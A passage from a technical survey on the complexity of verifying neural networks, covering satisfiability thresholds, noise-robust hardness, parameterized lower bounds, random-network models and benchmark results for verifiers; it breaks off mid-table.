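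Proving that one of these networks is safe amounts to refuting its formula, so even better verifiers face the same barrier as refutation algorithms. With 10,000 inputs, known efficient algorithms can refute formulas only from about a million clauses up, ignoring constant factors, which is 400 ReLUs per input. Between 17 and 400 ReLUs per input, almost every network in the family is safe, but no known polynomial-time verifier can prove it for most of them.

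Thresholds can therefore occur in network verification, but the number 17 depends on how the formulas are translated into networks. With Sälzer and Lange's network for the same formulas, which has 2n + m ReLUs, the switch comes at about 6.27 ReLUs per input. For a network that doesn't encode a formula, the ratio has no known connection with whether a specification holds. For example, an image classifier with 784 inputs and 500 ReLUs has fewer than one ReLU per input, but this is no reason to expect a violation.

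The threshold would matter for a trained network only if the network resembled Soltanalian's networks in structure as well as size. In those networks, each ReLU takes at most three inputs, the weights repeat a few exact values, and each group of four ReLUs enforces one random constraint. There is no obvious reason why training would produce any of these features.

### Noise on the weights

If hard networks depend on weights of exactly 2/3 or 1/3, a little random noise might make them easier to verify, and the weights of trained networks are noisy anyway. Similarly, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, takes exponential time on specially constructed problems, but Spielman and Teng showed that its expected running time is polynomial after slight random changes to any problem. Their approach, smoothed analysis, lets an adversary choose the problem and then averages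 the running time over the noise.

Soltanalian proved that noise does not make exact verification easy in this way. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, on every weight and bias, while the original values lie between −1 and 1. If some verifier always answered correctly and its expected running time were polynomial in the network's size, whatever the original network, then every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm with a small chance of error. Complexity theorists consider that very unlikely. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

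The proof needs a margin that grows with the network, because more weights also mean more total noise. To get one, it uses a theorem of Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. For a satisfiable formula with m clauses, the network's maximum is m/3. Otherwise it is at most 3m/10. Soltanalian sets the specification's bound halfway between these values, leaving a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on either side. The noise changes the output by at most about 0.009m on average. The chance that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is roughly 1 in 3,000 for 64 clauses and shrinks quickly for longer formulas. A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore give a fast way to tell the two kinds of formula apart, by building the network, adding the noise and running the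 verifier.

The threshold family doesn't have this protection. Its two cases differ by a single clause, so the maximum changes by only 1/3, however large m is. Soltanalian compared both kinds of margin on networks made of copies of an eight-clause block, measuring the noise level at which a condition guaranteeing that noise doesn't change the answer held half the time. When the margin grew with the number of blocks, that level was about 0.0011 with either one block or 128. With a fixed margin, it fell from 0.0012 with one block to 0.0000085 with 128.

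Lowering the specification's bound by a small fixed fraction of m gives the threshold family a margin that grows with m. The output then exceeds the bound whenever the formula is satisfiable or nearly satisfiable. By Panchenko's theorem, every assignment violates a fixed fraction of the clauses well above the threshold, so the specification still holds there by a margin. The change from failing to holding occurs at a slightly higher density, but it no longer depends on exact weights.

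Soltanalian states that the theorem concerns the worst choice of original network and does not predict how long verifiers take on trained ones. The theorem does not rule out fast algorithms for networks with few inputs, few unstable neurons, a special architecture, or large margins from training. The noise affects only the network, not the input region or the specification's bound.

### Networks with few inputs

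In the hard examples so far, the number of inputs grows with the size of the encoded problem. Many controllers have only a few inputs, such as a position and a speed, and verifying them can be tractable. Ferlez and Shoukry prove in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that, for a fixed number of inputs, the time to verify a network with one hidden layer grows only polynomially with its number of ReLUs.

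Their algorithm divides the input space into regions on which the network is linear, then solves a linear program on each region for each condition on the output. The regions are separated by the flat boundaries where each ReLU switches between off and on, which are lines if there are two inputs and planes if there are three. With two inputs, 100 ReLUs create at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of on and off. With ten inputs, the limit is about 19 trillion. The running time is therefore exponential in the number of inputs. This doesn't contradict the translation from 3-SAT, because that translation needs a separate input for each variable.

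Ferlez and Shoukry obtain a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which take the minimum of each of several groups of linear functions and output the largest of those minimums. These networks can represent any function that a ReLU network can. But a lattice network may need exponentially more neurons than a deep network to represent the same function, so converting a deep network to this form may not make it easier to verify overall.

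For general networks with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n ReLUs each, enumerating the regions takes about n^(hd) steps, times a polynomial factor. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) asked whether d can be removed from the exponent of n. With ten inputs, for example, an algorithm that took 2ᵈ × n² steps would be practical for large networks, but one that took n¹⁰ steps would not. In their 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues gave an algorithm without d in the exponent of n for a related problem, deciding whether a single layer of ReLUs ever gives two different inputs the same output. It takes (d + 1)ᵈ steps, times a polynomial factor. With five inputs, (d + 1)ᵈ is 7,776, however many ReLUs there are.

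Verification probably has no such algorithm, even with one hidden layer. The proof starts from a graph whose nodes fall into k groups. The problem is to decide whether one can pick a node from each group so that a line joins every two chosen nodes, which makes them a clique. The network has one input for each group, and each node gets a whole number from a list in which no two pairs have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13. Three ReLUs per node produce a spike of height 1 where an input equals that node's number. Three more ReLUs per line produce a ridge of height 1 where two inputs add up to the sum for that line.

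If the graph has such a clique, entering the numbers of its nodes hits every spike and ridge, and the output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2. Otherwise, every input misses at least one spike or ridge, and the maximum is at least 1 lower. For ten groups, the maximum is 55 with a clique and at most 54 without one. The network then has only ten inputs, even though the graph may have thousands of nodes. A verifier whose running time was some function of d times a polynomial would therefore find cliques in time of the same form, with k in place of d, which no known algorithm does. Complexity theorists call problems at least this hard W[1]-hard, and the usual assumption that they have no such algorithm is FPT ≠ W[1].

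Each additional hidden layer makes verification hard for a higher level of the same hierarchy. With unlimited depth, verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single numerical input, because the early layers can extract the input's digits one by one, so one number can encode a list of choices.

Froese and colleagues also give some exceptions. A network is input-convex if all its weights after the first layer are non-negative, which makes its output a convex function of its input. For such networks, they compute the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to a change in input, which bounds how far a perturbation can move the output. This takes time 2ᵈ times a polynomial if perturbations are measured by the largest change in any one input, as in local robustness, and polynomial time if they are measured by the sum of the absolute changes. For straight-line distance,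 several groups proved in 2026 that computing the exact constant is W[1]-hard even for these networks, although good approximations are easier to compute.

Verification is still hard in the worst case when a network's weights are small and sparse, because the clique networks have such weights. The researchers write that it is unclear what natural assumptions would make verification easy, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them.

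### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

NP-hardness does not say how much time a problem needs beyond ruling out polynomial time if P differs from NP. For sharper lower bounds, researchers used to assume the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture about 3-SAT that an OpenAI model refuted in October 2026. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of the model's algorithm as

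2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

times a polynomial in the number of variables and clauses. The algorithm also counts the solutions. Another model had found a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT ten days before OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal version of Claude discovered the core of it with no human input.

The saving comes from the factor log log n / √log n, which shrinks to zero extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring the hidden constant, the factor is about 1.05 for 1,000 variables, so there is no saving. It is still 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables and reaches 0.13 only at 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Szeider calculated that the version of the algorithm that achieves this bound is just an exhaustive search below 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. For the version in the main text of OpenAI's paper, the limit is 2^(10¹⁰) variables. The refutation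 therefore changes what one can prove about verification without changing how long any verifier takes.

Several lower bounds for ReLU networks relied on ETH. Froese, Grillo and colleagues had used it to argue that enumerating regions is essentially optimal, since no algorithm could reduce the exponent from d to anything that grows more slowly. The 2024 paper had used it to rule out a subexponential test of whether a layer with m ReLUs and input dimension d maps two different inputs to the same output. Both statements may still be true, but neither now has a proof based on an assumption that anyone believes.

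| Result | Assumption | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verification takes more than polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Noise on the weights doesn't make every network easy | NP problems have no fast randomised algorithms | Unaffected |
| One hidden layer: no algorithm in time f(d) × polynomial | FPT ≠ W[1] | Unaffected |
| One hidden layer: no algorithm in time f(d) × N^(o(d)), where N is the input length | ETH | Assumption false, question open |
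| Same-output test for one layer: no algorithm in time 2^(o(m + d)) | ETH | Assumption false, question open |

The assumption FPT ≠ W[1] has lost some of its support. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that if the two classes were equal, 3-SAT would have a subexponential algorithm, and many people took this as a reason to think they differ. That argument no longer works now that 3-SAT has such an algorithm. The algorithm doesn't show that the classes are equal, though, because the implication runs in only one direction. FPT ≠ W[1] also can't simply replace ETH in the bounds that relied on it because, as Bläsius points out in *Parameterized Algorithms*, ruling out an exponent that grows more slowly than the parameter requires a stronger assumption.

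The new algorithm doesn't speed up every problem in NP either. Any such problem can be translated into 3-SAT, but the formula often has far more variables than the original problem had choices. Fortnow gives two examples, the travelling salesman problem and Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total. The best algorithms for these still take about 2ⁿ and 2^(n/2) steps, respectively. A subexponential algorithm for all of NP would have to solve 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(o(1))), far less than the new bound.

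Networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with one input per variable are an exception, because anyone who knows the formula can run the new algorithm on it directly. For an ordinary network, the translation to 3-SAT has to express the network's arithmetic as clauses. A fully connected layer with 100 inputs and 100 ReLUs has 10,000 weights. If each multiplication needed only ten variables, the formula would have 100,000 variables. The new algorithm would then have to reduce the exponent from 100,000 to 100 just to match a verifier that tries all 2¹⁰⁰ on/off combinations of the ReLUs.

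## Do random neural networks show a verification threshold?

Worst-case hardness proofs rely on networks that encode formulas or graphs, so these networks are a poor guide to typical ones. The simplest way to generate typical networks for study is to fix the number of units in each layer and draw the weights independently from a Gaussian distribution. These random networks are the natural counterpart of random formulas, and they have a sharp threshold for some specifications but not for others.

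### A network with squared units

The case that mathematicians understand best is a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of n units, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Suppose that the units' weight vectors v₁, …, vₙ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and that unit i enters the output with weight λᵢ. The output is then

λ₁(v₁·x)² + … + λₙ(vₙ·x)² = xᵀWx,

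where W is the symmetric matrix with eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ. Every symmetric matrix gives a network of this kind, so we can generate a random network by drawing a random W. Its entries above the diagonal are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/n, and those on the diagonal have variance 2/n. Each input is +1 or −1, and the specification requires that the output divided by n never exceed some number c.

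Physicists know this as the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, which describes a magnet in which every pair of atoms interacts with a random strength. For large n, the maximum output per input is about 1.526. Parisi predicted this value in 1979, and Talagrand later proved the formula behind it. Almost every large network therefore violates the specification if c is below 1.526 and meets it if c is above. The maximum hardly changes if inputs may take any value between −1 and 1, because the output, apart from the small diagonal terms, is linear in each input separately.

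Random testing does not reveal this maximum. With 10,000 inputs, the output per input on a random test has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.014, so a value of 1.5 is more than 100 standard deviations from the mean.

An upper bound, however, takes little computation. For every input x, xᵀWx is at most n times the largest eigenvalue of W, because x has squared length n. Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019) note in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* that this eigenvalue is about 2 for large n, so the bound proves the specification whenever c is above 2. The bound is 31% too high because the best real-valued vector is the top eigenvector, whose entries are far from being all +1 or −1. Rounding each entry to its sign gives a valid input with an output of about 1.273n.

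### Finding the largest output

*Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Montanari, 2018) gives an algorithm that, for any fixed ε, however small, finds an input whose output is at least 1 − ε times the maximum, in time proportional to n². The algorithm treats the inputs as real numbers, changes them in many small steps and rounds them to +1 or −1 at the end. Each step multiplies a vector by W, corrects for having used the same W before, and moves in a direction nearly perpendicular to the earlier moves. The solution of Parisi's equations determines how far each input moves.

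The proof needed a condition on how near-best inputs are arranged. Suppose we draw two inputs at random, favouring those with high outputs, and measure their overlap, defined here as their scalar product divided by n. The condition is that the possible sizes of the overlap in large networks fill a whole interval from 0 to some maximum when the preference for high outputs is strong enough. A gap in this interval would suggest that near-best inputs may be hard to find, much as the overlap gap in random k-SAT causes stable algorithms to fail.

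Physicists had long believed that there was no gap. Lopatto (2026) proved this in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* for every strength of preference at which the overlap isn't simply zero. Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*, extended the result to the limit in which only the best inputs count, using a proof that ChatGPT 5.6 generated. Montanari's theorem therefore no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

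High accuracy is also computationally feasible. Montanari's theorem didn't bound how fast the work grows as ε shrinks, and a later analysis gave a bound exponential in a power of 1/ε. *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model* (Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) reduced the work to order n²/ε for large enough n, so halving the error only doubles the work. This count excludes the work of solving Parisi's equations, which are the same for every network.

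### Certifying a bound

Finding an input with a high output gives a lower bound on the maximum, but proving the specification requires an upper bound. The upper bound must be correct for every matrix, including rare ones, just as a refutation algorithm must never reject a satisfiable formula. Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein gave evidence that no efficient method can certify any fixed bound below 2.

With 10,000 inputs, only about 67 of the 10,000 eigenvalues exceed 1.9. An output of 1.98 per input would therefore require at least 80% of the input vector's squared length to lie in the 67-dimensional space that their eigenvectors span. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick via Planted Affine Planes* (Ghosh, Jeronimo and colleagues, 2020) cites a result that a vector of +1s and −1s can have only about 2/π, or 64%, of its squared length in a random space whose dimension is small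 compared with n. Almost every such network therefore has no input vector that produces an output that high, but proving this for a given W seems to require searching through exponentially many possibilities.

Bandeira and colleagues made this precise with a second family of matrices. They draw a random W, keep its eigenvalues, and rotate its eigenvectors so that the span of those with the largest eigenvalues nearly contains a hidden vector of +1s and −1s. The output on this vector is close to 2 per input, so a bound of 1.9 is false for the altered matrices. A method that certified this bound for most random matrices could never certify it for the altered ones, so it could tell the two families apart.

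Their evidence that no efficient method can do this is that low-degree polynomials can't. A test based on such a polynomial adds up products of a few matrix entries at a time and compares the total with what a random matrix would give. In many statistical problems, these tests work exactly where the best known algorithms do, so researchers often treat their failure as a sign that a problem is hard.

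That inference has since weakened. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, disproved a general conjecture behind it, and Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, disproved the version for polynomial-time algorithms. Mao used error-correcting codes to build random graphs in which any small set of possible connections looks exactly like a series of coin tosses. Low-degree tests therefore cannot distinguish these graphs from ones built by coin tosses, but a test that computes the rank of a matrix can do so quickly, even after some noise is added.

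Neither counterexample concerns the matrices of Bandeira and colleagues. Buhai and colleagues also described random matrices that low-degree tests can't tell apart, although their largest eigenvalues differ. Comparing eigenvalues can't work on the matrices of Bandeira and colleagues, because the hidden input leaves all the eigenvalues unchanged. A test based on eigenvectors is harder to rule out, because the altered matrices differ from random ones only in their eigenvectors. *Low-degree hardness rules out eigenvalue tests but not eigenvector tests* (2026) draws this distinction in general.

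Ghosh and colleagues proved an unconditional limit on sum of squares, the proof system that includes spectral refutation of random formulas. For some δ > 0, sum-of-squares proofs of degree up to n^δ can't establish any fixed bound below 2. This rules out every polynomial-time method in that family, though a method of another kind might still succeed.

| Bound c on the output per input | Does the specification hold? | What efficient methods can do |
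|---|---|---|
| Below 1.526 | No | Find a violation |
| Between 1.526 and 2 | Yes | No known method proves it |
| Above 2 | Yes | Prove it with the largest eigenvalue |

The number c is a control parameter that can be read from the specification, W comes from a defined ensemble, and the change at 1.526 becomes sharper as n grows. Violations are easy to find for any fixed c below 1.526, and proofs seem infeasible to find from 1.526 to 2, so the difficulty doesn't peak at 1.526. The upper end of this hard region stays at 2 for all large networks, whereas efficient refutation of random 3-SAT needs a clause density that grows with the number of variables.

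### Adversarial examples in random ReLU networks

The main results on ReLU networks with random weights concern local robustness. The network has d inputs and one output, and its answer is the sign of that output. An adversarial example for a given input is a nearby input that gets the opposite answer.

A single linear function shows how close such an input usually is. The shortest change to x that flips the sign of w·x has length |w·x|/|w|, the length of x's component along w. If w is random, this is typically about 1/√d of the length of x, or about 3.6% for an image with 784 pixels and 0.26% for a colour image with 150,528 values.

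In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Daniely and Schacham studied random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for most inputs, following the gradient finds a change that flips the answer and is about 1/√d of the input's length, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input's dimension. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues then proved a similar result for general two-layer networks. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended it to any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), and Montanari and Wu studied activation functions other than ReLU in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022).

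Bartlett and colleagues explain the result by showing that these networks are almost linear near a typical input. Moving the input switches some units on or off, but the gradient hardly changes, even over distances much longer than that needed to flip the answer, so a single step along the gradient is enough to produce a violation.

We can also use their proof to work out how the critical radius varies, meaning the perturbation size up to which the network's answer on a given input stays the same. For a fixed input, the gradient of a random network points in a uniformly random direction, so the critical radius is close to the length of the input's projection onto a random direction. When the network is large, this radius, in units of the input's length divided by √d, follows the distribution of the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable.

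| Radius, in units of (input length)/√d | Share of random networks with a violation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 99.7% |

These shares are nearly the same for a thousand inputs as for a million. Larger networks fail at a smaller fraction of the input's length, but the transition is always about as wide as the typical critical radius. Random ReLU networks therefore have a predictable scale at which robustness fails, but no sharp threshold like that of random 3-SAT.

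Robustness specifications often limit the change in each coordinate instead of the total length of the change. If a typical coordinate has size 1, the near-linear approximation gives a critical change of roughly 1.25/√d per coordinate. This is about 0.045 for 784 inputs and 0.003 for 150,528.

Proving that a network is robust below its critical radius may be much harder than finding a violation above it. A simple certificate multiplies the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. If all layers have the same large width d and the weights have variance 1/d, this factor is 2 for each hidden layer. The actual gradient shrinks by a factor of √2 per hidden layer, because about half the units are off. The certified radius is therefore too small by a factor of about 2.8 for each hidden layer, or about 180 for five. Better verifiers can reduce this gap, but the theorems on adversarial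 examples do not show how much an efficient verifier could reduce it.

Sensitivity also depends on depth. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network can compute an almost constant function. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but only because its output barely changes with its input. They write that they don't know how sensitivity changes between these extremes of depth.

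### Collisions

In both kinds of network discussed so far, violations are easy to find when they exist. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) describes random networks whose violations seem hard to find even though there are exponentially many. The specification is that no two different inputs give the same output. A pair that breaks it is called a collision, and cryptographers want functions whose collisions nobody can find.

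The network has a single layer with N weights, each +1 or −1, and it labels P random data points. To label a point, it computes a weighted sum and applies a square wave, which alternates between +1 and −1 each time the sum changes by δ. The data stay fixed and the weights are the input, so a collision is two different weight settings that produce the same list of P labels. The control parameter is α = P/N, the number of labels per weight.

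A first-moment calculation predicts that collisions between weight settings that agree on about half their weights should exist up to α = 2 and not beyond. There are 2²ᴺ ordered pairs of weight settings, and most are of this kind. Such a pair gives any one data point the same label with probability ½, so the expected number of collisions is about 2^(2N − P), which falls below 1 when α exceeds 2. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 data points, there should be about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ collisions. Searches of all weight settings in networks with up to 24 weights agreed with this calculation.

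Benedetti and colleagues looked for an overlap gap among groups of five collisions to predict where collisions become hard to find. With δ = 0.6, the gap appears at α ≈ 0.9. For α between about 0.9 and 2, collisions exist but stable algorithms should fail to find them, and the researchers conjecture that every efficient algorithm fails. The calculation assumes that the collisions in a group are arranged symmetrically. They checked this in special cases and on small networks, but did not prove it in general.

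The experiments used a message-passing algorithm, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight, on networks with up to 32,000 weights. It found collisions only up to α of about 0.15, and as α approached this value, the number of steps grew as an ever higher power of N. The range from 0.15 to 0.9 remains unexplained. A better algorithm might succeed there, or the overlap gap might begin at a lower α than the calculation shows. Larger groups can reveal a gap at lower α, and in the limit of small δ the predicted onset falls towards zero as the groups grow.

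The square wave was chosen to suit cryptography and is unusual in a neural network. The researchers found a similar hard region when the wave stops after a fixed number of oscillations, so the hardness doesn't depend on the wave being periodic. They concluded that the frequency of the sign changes matters most. A ReLU doesn't oscillate, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary networks.

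### Random and trained weights

Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, which undermines the calculations above. A random weight vector is almost unrelated to any particular image, so the output is small compared with how far a well-chosen change to the image can shift it. Training increases the output on real examples by aligning the weights with differences between the classes.

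Suppose that images have 784 pixels of typical size 1 and that the averages of two classes differ by 0.2 in every pixel, which puts the averages 5.6 units apart. A trained linear classifier whose weights follow this difference can place its boundary halfway between the averages, 2.8 units from each. The boundary of a random classifier is typically less than 1 unit from an image. If the number of pixels d increases and the difference in each pixel stays the same, the trained classifier's distance grows as √d, while the random classifier's distance doesn't change.

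In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers and 100 units per hidden layer to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They scaled each 784-pixel image to length 28 so that the random-network theory predicts a critical radius of about 1. Gradient descent found adversarial examples for most of the 1,000 test images at a distance of a few units, which is somewhat further than the theory predicts but on roughly the same scale. The experiment included no untrained networks for comparison, and gradient descent may have missed closer adversarial examples.

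Training could also change how hard a property is to certify. Suppose that training the network with squared units adds a strong pattern to its random matrix, so that W becomes the random matrix plus 5uuᵀ, where u is a vector of +1s and −1s divided by √n. The largest eigenvalue is then about 5.2, and setting the inputs to match the pattern gives an output of about 5 per input. The certified bound is therefore at most 4% too high, compared with 31% for the purely random network. But a pattern does not always make certification easier, since the altered matrices of Bandeira and colleagues also contain one and have the same eigenvalues as random matrices.

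It is an empirical question which of these cases trained networks resemble. Bartlett and colleagues leave open even the question of whether a network with random initial weights stays nearly linear after training.

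## Where do neural network verifiers slow down in practice?

On trained networks, verifiers tend to run out of time near the point where the answer changes from robust to not robust. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* when they varied the perturbation radius, the amount by which each pixel of an image may change. They tested three small fully connected networks on ten images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each image that a network classified correctly, they first tried 20 radii between 0.001 and 0.4, then approached the change from both sides in steps of 0.002 until the solver timed out. Each run could last up to an hour.

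| Network | Proved robust | Violation found | Timed out | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 104 | 10 | 144 | 2 |
| Two hidden layers of 256 units | 118 | 26 | 138 | 1 |
| Four hidden layers of 256 units | 63 | 0 | 192 | 0 |

Of the 798 runs, 474 (59%) timed out, and Bosman and colleagues report that timeouts were especially common where the answer changes. The 59% would not hold at a typical radius, because the second stage deliberately chose radii near the change.

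The sweep shows running time rising as the radius approaches the change from below, but it doesn't show it falling again above the change. Most runs in which the researchers expected a violation also timed out. They used SYMPHONY, a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear optimisation problems with some whole-number variables. Here those variables record whether each ReLU is on or off. Unlike specialised verifiers, SYMPHONY has no dedicated attacks for finding violations.

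Many of the timeouts also depended on how the solver began its search. The study mainly tested warm starts, in which the solver reuses the search tree and other results from a similar problem it has already solved. With warm starts, SYMPHONY solved 300 of the 474 problems that had timed out. A one-hour timeout is therefore weak evidence that a problem is hard in itself.

### Pixel budgets and confidence thresholds

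Other specifications limit how many pixels may change but let each changed pixel take any value. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, tested budgets of three to six pixels on eleven networks that classify digits or clothing. They first ran an attack and removed every image with a known violation within the budget. They then gave their verifier, FocusBranch, half an hour for each remaining image and compared it with CoVerD+top-t-GP, the strongest earlier verifier for this kind of specification.

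| Pixels that may change | Possible sets of pixels | Images left | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by the earlier verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 million | 940 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 16 billion | 849 | 98.8% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 740 | 86.6% | 50.7% |
| 6 | 320 trillion | 646 | 56.8% | 20.3% |

Two harder networks, which the researchers tested only at three pixels, bring the FocusBranch figure there down to 99.8%.

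The success rate falls steadily, even though the number of pixel sets grows about four-million-fold between three pixels and six. FocusBranch can often prove a whole group of sets safe with a single bound, so its work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of sets. A larger pixel budget also leaves less margin on each image, and this experiment can't separate that effect from the growth in sets. Some of the unproved images may have violations that the attack missed.

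The earlier verifier's success rate starts to fall at a budget about one pixel smaller, so the point at which proofs become difficult depends partly on the verifier. Network size is a poor predictor of difficulty. At six pixels, FocusBranch verified 89% of the remaining images for one convolutional network with 3,604 neurons, but 40% for another of the same size trained on images of clothing. It verified 22% for a fully connected network with only 1,000 neurons.

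*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) varies the confidence threshold in a robustness specification. The specification covers a large region of inputs instead of the neighbourhood of one image. If the network classifies an input with confidence above the threshold, every input within a distance ε must get the same class. A weaker, symmetric version requires this only when the network is confident about both inputs. The verifier tracks pairs of nearby inputs through the network together, bounds how far their outputs can differ, and splits the region when the bound is inconclusive. Each run had a two-hour limit.

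The table gives results for three networks. The first, ACAS Xu, has 300 ReLUs and advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The second has 80 ReLUs and classifies particles at CERN. The third has 500 ReLUs and recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings.

| Confidence threshold | ACAS Xu, ε = 0.001 | Particles, ε = 0.001 | Activities, symmetric version, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Timeout | Timeout | Violation found in 11 s |
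| 0.7 | Proved in 6,742 s | Timeout | Timeout |
| 0.8 | Not reported | Timeout | Timeout |
| 0.9 | Not reported | Proved in 0.7 s | Proved in 11 s |
| 0.99 | Proved in 182 s | Proved in 2.4 s | Proved in 7 s |

A higher threshold makes the proof easier because it rules out more potential violations. For the network's confidence to exceed τ, the highest score must lead every other score by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)). The minimum lead is 4.6 at a threshold of 0.99, 0.85 at 0.7 and 0.41 at 0.6. On the symmetric version for ACAS Xu, the verifier needed 2,838 splits at 0.99 and 168,798 at 0.6.

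Athavale and colleagues describe the ACAS Xu times as a smooth trade-off, but the particle network's running time drops sharply, from more than two hours at 0.8 to less than a second at 0.9. On the activity network, the verifier quickly finds a violation at 0.6 and quickly proves the property at 0.9, but times out in between. Of these experiments, this one most clearly resembles random 3-SAT, although the pattern comes from five thresholds on a single network. The ACAS Xu property may hold only trivially at 0.99, because it holds whenever no input in the region reaches that confidence, and the researchers found none that does.

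### Why proofs take longer than violations

Most modern verifiers begin with an attack and look for a proof only if the attack fails. A typical attack starts from an input in the permitted region and follows the gradient to reduce the correct class's lead. It moves back into the region whenever it leaves.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) write in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that attacks often expose violations quickly, although they didn't measure how often. If they are right, few violations use much of a verifier's time. Robust cases with a wide margin also take little time, because the first bounds are enough to prove them. The long runs would then be mostly robust cases with little margin, along with the violations that attacks miss.

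The running time of a verifier with a good attack should therefore rise as the radius approaches the critical radius from below, then drop soon after the radius exceeds it. SYMPHONY's long runs on both sides are consistent with this explanation, since it has no attack to shorten the runs above the critical radius.

### What makes an instance difficult

Troxell and colleagues proposed a Difficulty Profile made up of five quantities that one can estimate without running a full verifier:

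- **Minimum margin:** the smallest lead of the correct class over the others at any sampled input in the region.
- **Relaxation gap:** the difference between this margin and the lower bound that interval arithmetic gives for it, divided by the size of the margin.
- **Unstable fraction:** the share of neurons that are unstable according to interval bounds.
- **Local complexity:** the logarithm of the number of clearly different gradients at the sampled inputs, which serves as a rough count of the linear regions.
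- **Effective dimension:** the number of inputs over which the network's sensitivity is spread. It is 1 if only one input matters and r if r inputs matter equally.

The earlier two-unit network shows how the first two are related. For x between −1 and 3, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) has a true maximum of 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3.

| Property | Smallest margin | Interval bound on the margin | Relaxation gap |
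|---|---|---|---|
| f ≤ 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| f ≤ 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| f ≤ 1.1 | 0.1 | −1.9 | 20 |
| f ≤ 1.01 | 0.01 | −1.99 | 200 |

Interval arithmetic alone proves the property when the gap is below 1. The bound is too loose by 2 in every row, so the gap grows only because the margin shrinks. A large gap can therefore mean a loose relaxation, a small margin or both. The other three quantities are the same in every row: both neurons are unstable, the function has three linear pieces, and there is one input. Yet a verifier that splits the range needs one part for the first property and eight for the last.

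On real benchmarks, different groups of difficult problems stand out on different measures. In a set of 90 problems on fully connected digit classifiers, the last 16 have relaxation gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the others. In a set of 30 problems on convolutional networks, seven were each proved by at most two of five verifiers, and all seven have effective dimensions above 1,000. The unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective dimension was small.

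Troxell and colleagues also considered the number of parameters as a component but rejected it because it "does not distinguish easy large networks from hard small ones". They don't claim that the five quantities fully predict running time. The margin is particularly hard to estimate by sampling when there are many inputs, because random samples can miss the worst input by a lot, as they do in the random network with squared units.

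### Five verifiers on problems with known answers

When every verifier times out on a benchmark problem, usually nobody knows whether the property holds. Troxell and colleagues avoided this by constructing 225 problems in which the network is robust by design. One construction uses pairs of neurons that can't both be off. Suppose their inputs are 1 + s and 1 − s, where s is between −3 and 3. Each input ranges from −2 to 4, so both neurons are unstable. But the inputs always add up to 2, so the larger one is at least 1. A relaxation that treats the neurons separately allows both to be off at once, so it can't prove the property without splitting.

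For another 31 problems, the researchers computed a network's exact critical radius with a mixed-integer solver, then tested whether verifiers could prove robustness at a fixed fraction of that radius, from 50% to more than 99.9%. These networks had to be small enough for the mixed-integer solver to finish.

Each verifier had ten minutes per problem. The last two columns give the number of proofs for the neuron pairs and the exact-radius problems.

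| Verifier | Proved, of 225 | Timeout or no verdict | False violation | Error or unsupported | Neuron pairs, of 14 | Exact radius, of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 19 |
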